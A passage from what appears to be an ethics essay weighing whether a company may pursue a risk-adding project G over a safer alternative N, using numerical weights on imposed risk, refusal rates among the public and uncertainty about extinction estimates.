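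The verdict changes at a bystander weight of 1.25 (1 divided by 0.8), which is much lower than any weight that would explain why Engineer may not kill one person to save two.

G may become necessary if N is less useful. Let n be the risk that N removes and w the weight on added risk. G passes the comparison with N only if

3.5 − n ≥ 0.8 × w.

| Weight on added risk | Is G better than doing nothing? | G is necessary if N removes no more than |
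|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2.7 points |
| 1.25 | Yes | 2.5 points |
| 3 | Yes | 1.1 points |
| 5 | No | G is never justified |

At a weight of three, N rules out G even if N removes only a third as much risk as G. So it matters a great deal whether a company has looked for a safer project, because a company that has compared G only with doing nothing can't know whether G is justified.

The best argument for a weight of one is that G adds and removes risk for the same people. It reduces everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points, while N reduces it by 2.3. If people care only about that chance, they should all prefer G. In that case they are beneficiaries, like the surgeon's patient, and nobody has to accept a greater danger for someone else's sake.

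The argument is much weaker if some people refuse the exchange. Suppose those who accept have a weight of one and those who refuse have a weight of three. Once an eighth of the population refuse, the average weight reaches 1.25. If the company can't count the extra benefit to people who refuse, as Parry's account implies, G fails once about 8 per cent refuse. Small differences in public opinion could therefore decide whether G is permissible, even if most people support it.

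The source of the danger that G removes also matters. If the company helped create the race that makes its rival so careless, then, like the arsonist, it can't use the rescue to reduce the weight of the new risk. This objection doesn't apply to G's protection against a natural pandemic.

Counting trillions of possible future lives would make the extra weight given to the living negligible and favour G again. But a company that chose G for this reason would impose a greater risk on people alive today for the sake of people who may never exist.

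Even at a weight of one, G's advantage over N is only 0.2 points. If G added 1.3 points of risk instead of 1, its extra risk would be 1.1 points, more than its extra benefit, and it would fail at any weight of one or more. Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction that precisely. So before a company could reasonably choose G, it would need either good evidence that N would achieve much less than G, or a much larger gap between the two projects than in this example.
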